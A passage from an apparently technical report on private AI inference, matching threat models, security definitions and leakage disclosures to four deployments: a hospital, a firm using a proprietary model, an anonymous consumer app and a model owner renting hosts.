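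| OpenAI's Private Inference pilot | OpenAI's staff | The hardware, its attestation and the code inside | Flaws in attestation; alerts, if misuse monitoring is on |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Each party from the others' secrets | The hardware, the inspected code and the key management | Hardware flaws, supply-chain attacks, badly built or configured TEEs |

### A hospital querying an open-weight model

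The hospital should first consider running the model on its own machines, so that it doesn't have to send patient data to anyone. If it needs outside capacity, it must protect the prompts and the answers. The weights are public, so it does not need weight privacy, client-malicious security or circuit privacy.

The most likely threats are an employee or intruder who copies stored records, and a provider that saves money by running a smaller model. Input privacy against a semi-honest server is enough to protect against the first, provided the hospital has its own key. A fully encrypted protocol also protects the input from a malicious server, except against reaction attacks, in which the server returns a corrupted result and learns from how the client reacts. A doctor who receives garbled text will naturally try again, so the hospital should limit retries under any one key.

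Input privacy doesn't guarantee correct answers, but the hospital can rerun a random sample of queries on its own copy of the model. The server can't tell which queries will be checked, so if it cheated on 5% of queries, 100 checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. When comparing answers, the hospital has to allow for small errors from encrypted arithmetic. Sampling is reasonable when a clinician reads every answer, but software that acts on answers automatically should get a proof of correct computation with each one.

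The hospital should tell patients and regulators that the server can see when the hospital sends queries, how many it sends, which model it uses, and the length of each prompt and answer. The hospital should also pad standard forms to a common length.

### A firm querying a proprietary model

The firm wants to protect its documents and the model's answers, and the provider wants to protect its weights. The provider has to consider that someone at the firm may alter protocol messages to extract the model. The firm has to consider that the provider may later suffer a data breach, employ someone dishonest, or run a cheaper model than the one the firm pays for.

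A contract does not justify treating the firm as semi-honest, because the provider could not prove that the firm had altered its shares. A hybrid protocol therefore needs at least client-malicious security, and a fully encrypted protocol needs circuit privacy that also covers malformed keys and ciphertexts. In both cases, the provider should return only the chosen tokens, not the full probabilities.

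Client-malicious security assumes a semi-honest server. This protection is enough if a firm mainly fears that someone will steal stored records. If the provider competes with the firm, or the firm fears tampering by insiders, the protocol must also withstand a malicious server. A firm that needs a particular model should also ask for a commitment to the weights and proof that the server used them.

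Cryptographic protocols are not yet practical for the largest models. Das and colleagues found that the largest dense model run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024. They estimate that generating one token with a 70-billion-parameter model would take from about two minutes to several hours. A firm that needs a leading proprietary model will therefore usually have to choose attested hardware. Attested hardware also suits the provider, because the client receives no intermediate shares to alter.

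The provider should tell the firm that it sees text lengths, query times and any misuse alerts. In a hybrid protocol, the client also learns much of the architecture.

### A consumer app with anonymous clients

Users' prompts, answers and identities need protection, as do the model's weights if it is proprietary. Anyone can open several accounts, alter messages and pool the results, so the provider has to assume that clients may be malicious. The provider or an intruder may also keep records of what users ask. A court can demand these records, and *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites a lawsuit by the *New York Times* that compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A provider without the decryption key could hand over only ciphertexts and metadata.

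For a proprietary model, the weakest sufficient definition is security against malicious clients that holds even when many runs overlap, because attackers can coordinate several sessions. For an open-weight model, input privacy against a semi-honest server is enough, as in the hospital's case.

Anonymity conflicts with the query limits that slow model extraction, because a provider normally has to recognise users to count their queries. One compromise is to give each account a fixed number of anonymous, single-use credentials, so the server can enforce the limit without knowing which queries came from the same person. A relay run by another company can hide the user's network address, as long as the two companies do not collude. Evaluation keys as large as Bel-0's would be impractical on most phones.

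These protections don't help if the app sends the prompt elsewhere before encrypting it. Every definition assumes that an honest client runs the correct program, but here the provider writes that program and can update it at any time. The provider should therefore publish the source code and let outsiders confirm that the released app matches it. Its privacy notice should also disclose that it can see the time and size of each request, the user's network address if there is no relay, and any account or key that links requests.

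### A model owner renting another firm's machines

The model owner wants to hide the weights from the host, and its customers want to hide their prompts and answers. An administrator at the host could copy the machine's memory or a backup. The host could also open an ordinary customer account, so a definition that assumes hosts and customers never collude would be unrealistic.

If the weights are valuable, the owner should not assume that the host is semi-honest, because a malicious host could try an attack like Silver Platter. The weakest sufficient definition is therefore weight privacy against a malicious host that may collude with clients. Splitting the weights between two hosts meets this definition only if the hosts do not collude with each other and the protocol withstands malicious behaviour.

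With attested hardware, the owner encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a machine that proves it is running the right code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against keeping this key in the host's own key-management service, because the host could then decrypt the weights. They suggest a service on the owner's machines or inside the TEE, though each is harder to build securely. The owner must also revoke old code versions' access to the key, since an attacker could otherwise run a version with a known flaw.

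A deployment that hides the weights from the host can still expose the prompts, because the host can read every prompt if it decrypts customers' messages before passing them to the TEE. Customers should encrypt their prompts directly to the TEE to prevent this. If they also distrust the model owner, they need to be able to inspect the code inside the TEE.

The owner should expect the host to learn how many machines the model needs, roughly how large it is and how demand changes over time. This information could be valuable to a competitor. A thief who copies the encrypted weights could also keep them in the hope of obtaining the key later.

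| Deployment | Assets | Likely misbehaviour | Weakest sufficient definition | Leakage to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, open-weight model | Prompts and answers | Theft of stored records; use of a cheaper model | Input privacy against a semi-honest server, with spot checks of the answers | Query times and numbers, text lengths, choice of model |
| Firm, proprietary model | Documents and answers; weights | Weight extraction; data theft by insiders; use of a cheaper model | Client-malicious security; also security against a malicious server if the firm fears tampering | Text lengths, query times, misuse alerts, architecture |
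| Consumer app, anonymous clients | Prompts, answers and identities; weights if proprietary | Extraction with many accounts; logging of queries | Client-malicious security for overlapping runs; for open weights, input privacy against a semi-honest server | Request times and sizes, network addresses, anything that links requests |
| Model owner on rented machines | Weights; customers' prompts and answers | Copying by the host; collusion with a client | Weight and input privacy against a malicious host that may collude with clients | Approximate model size, number of machines, customer demand |
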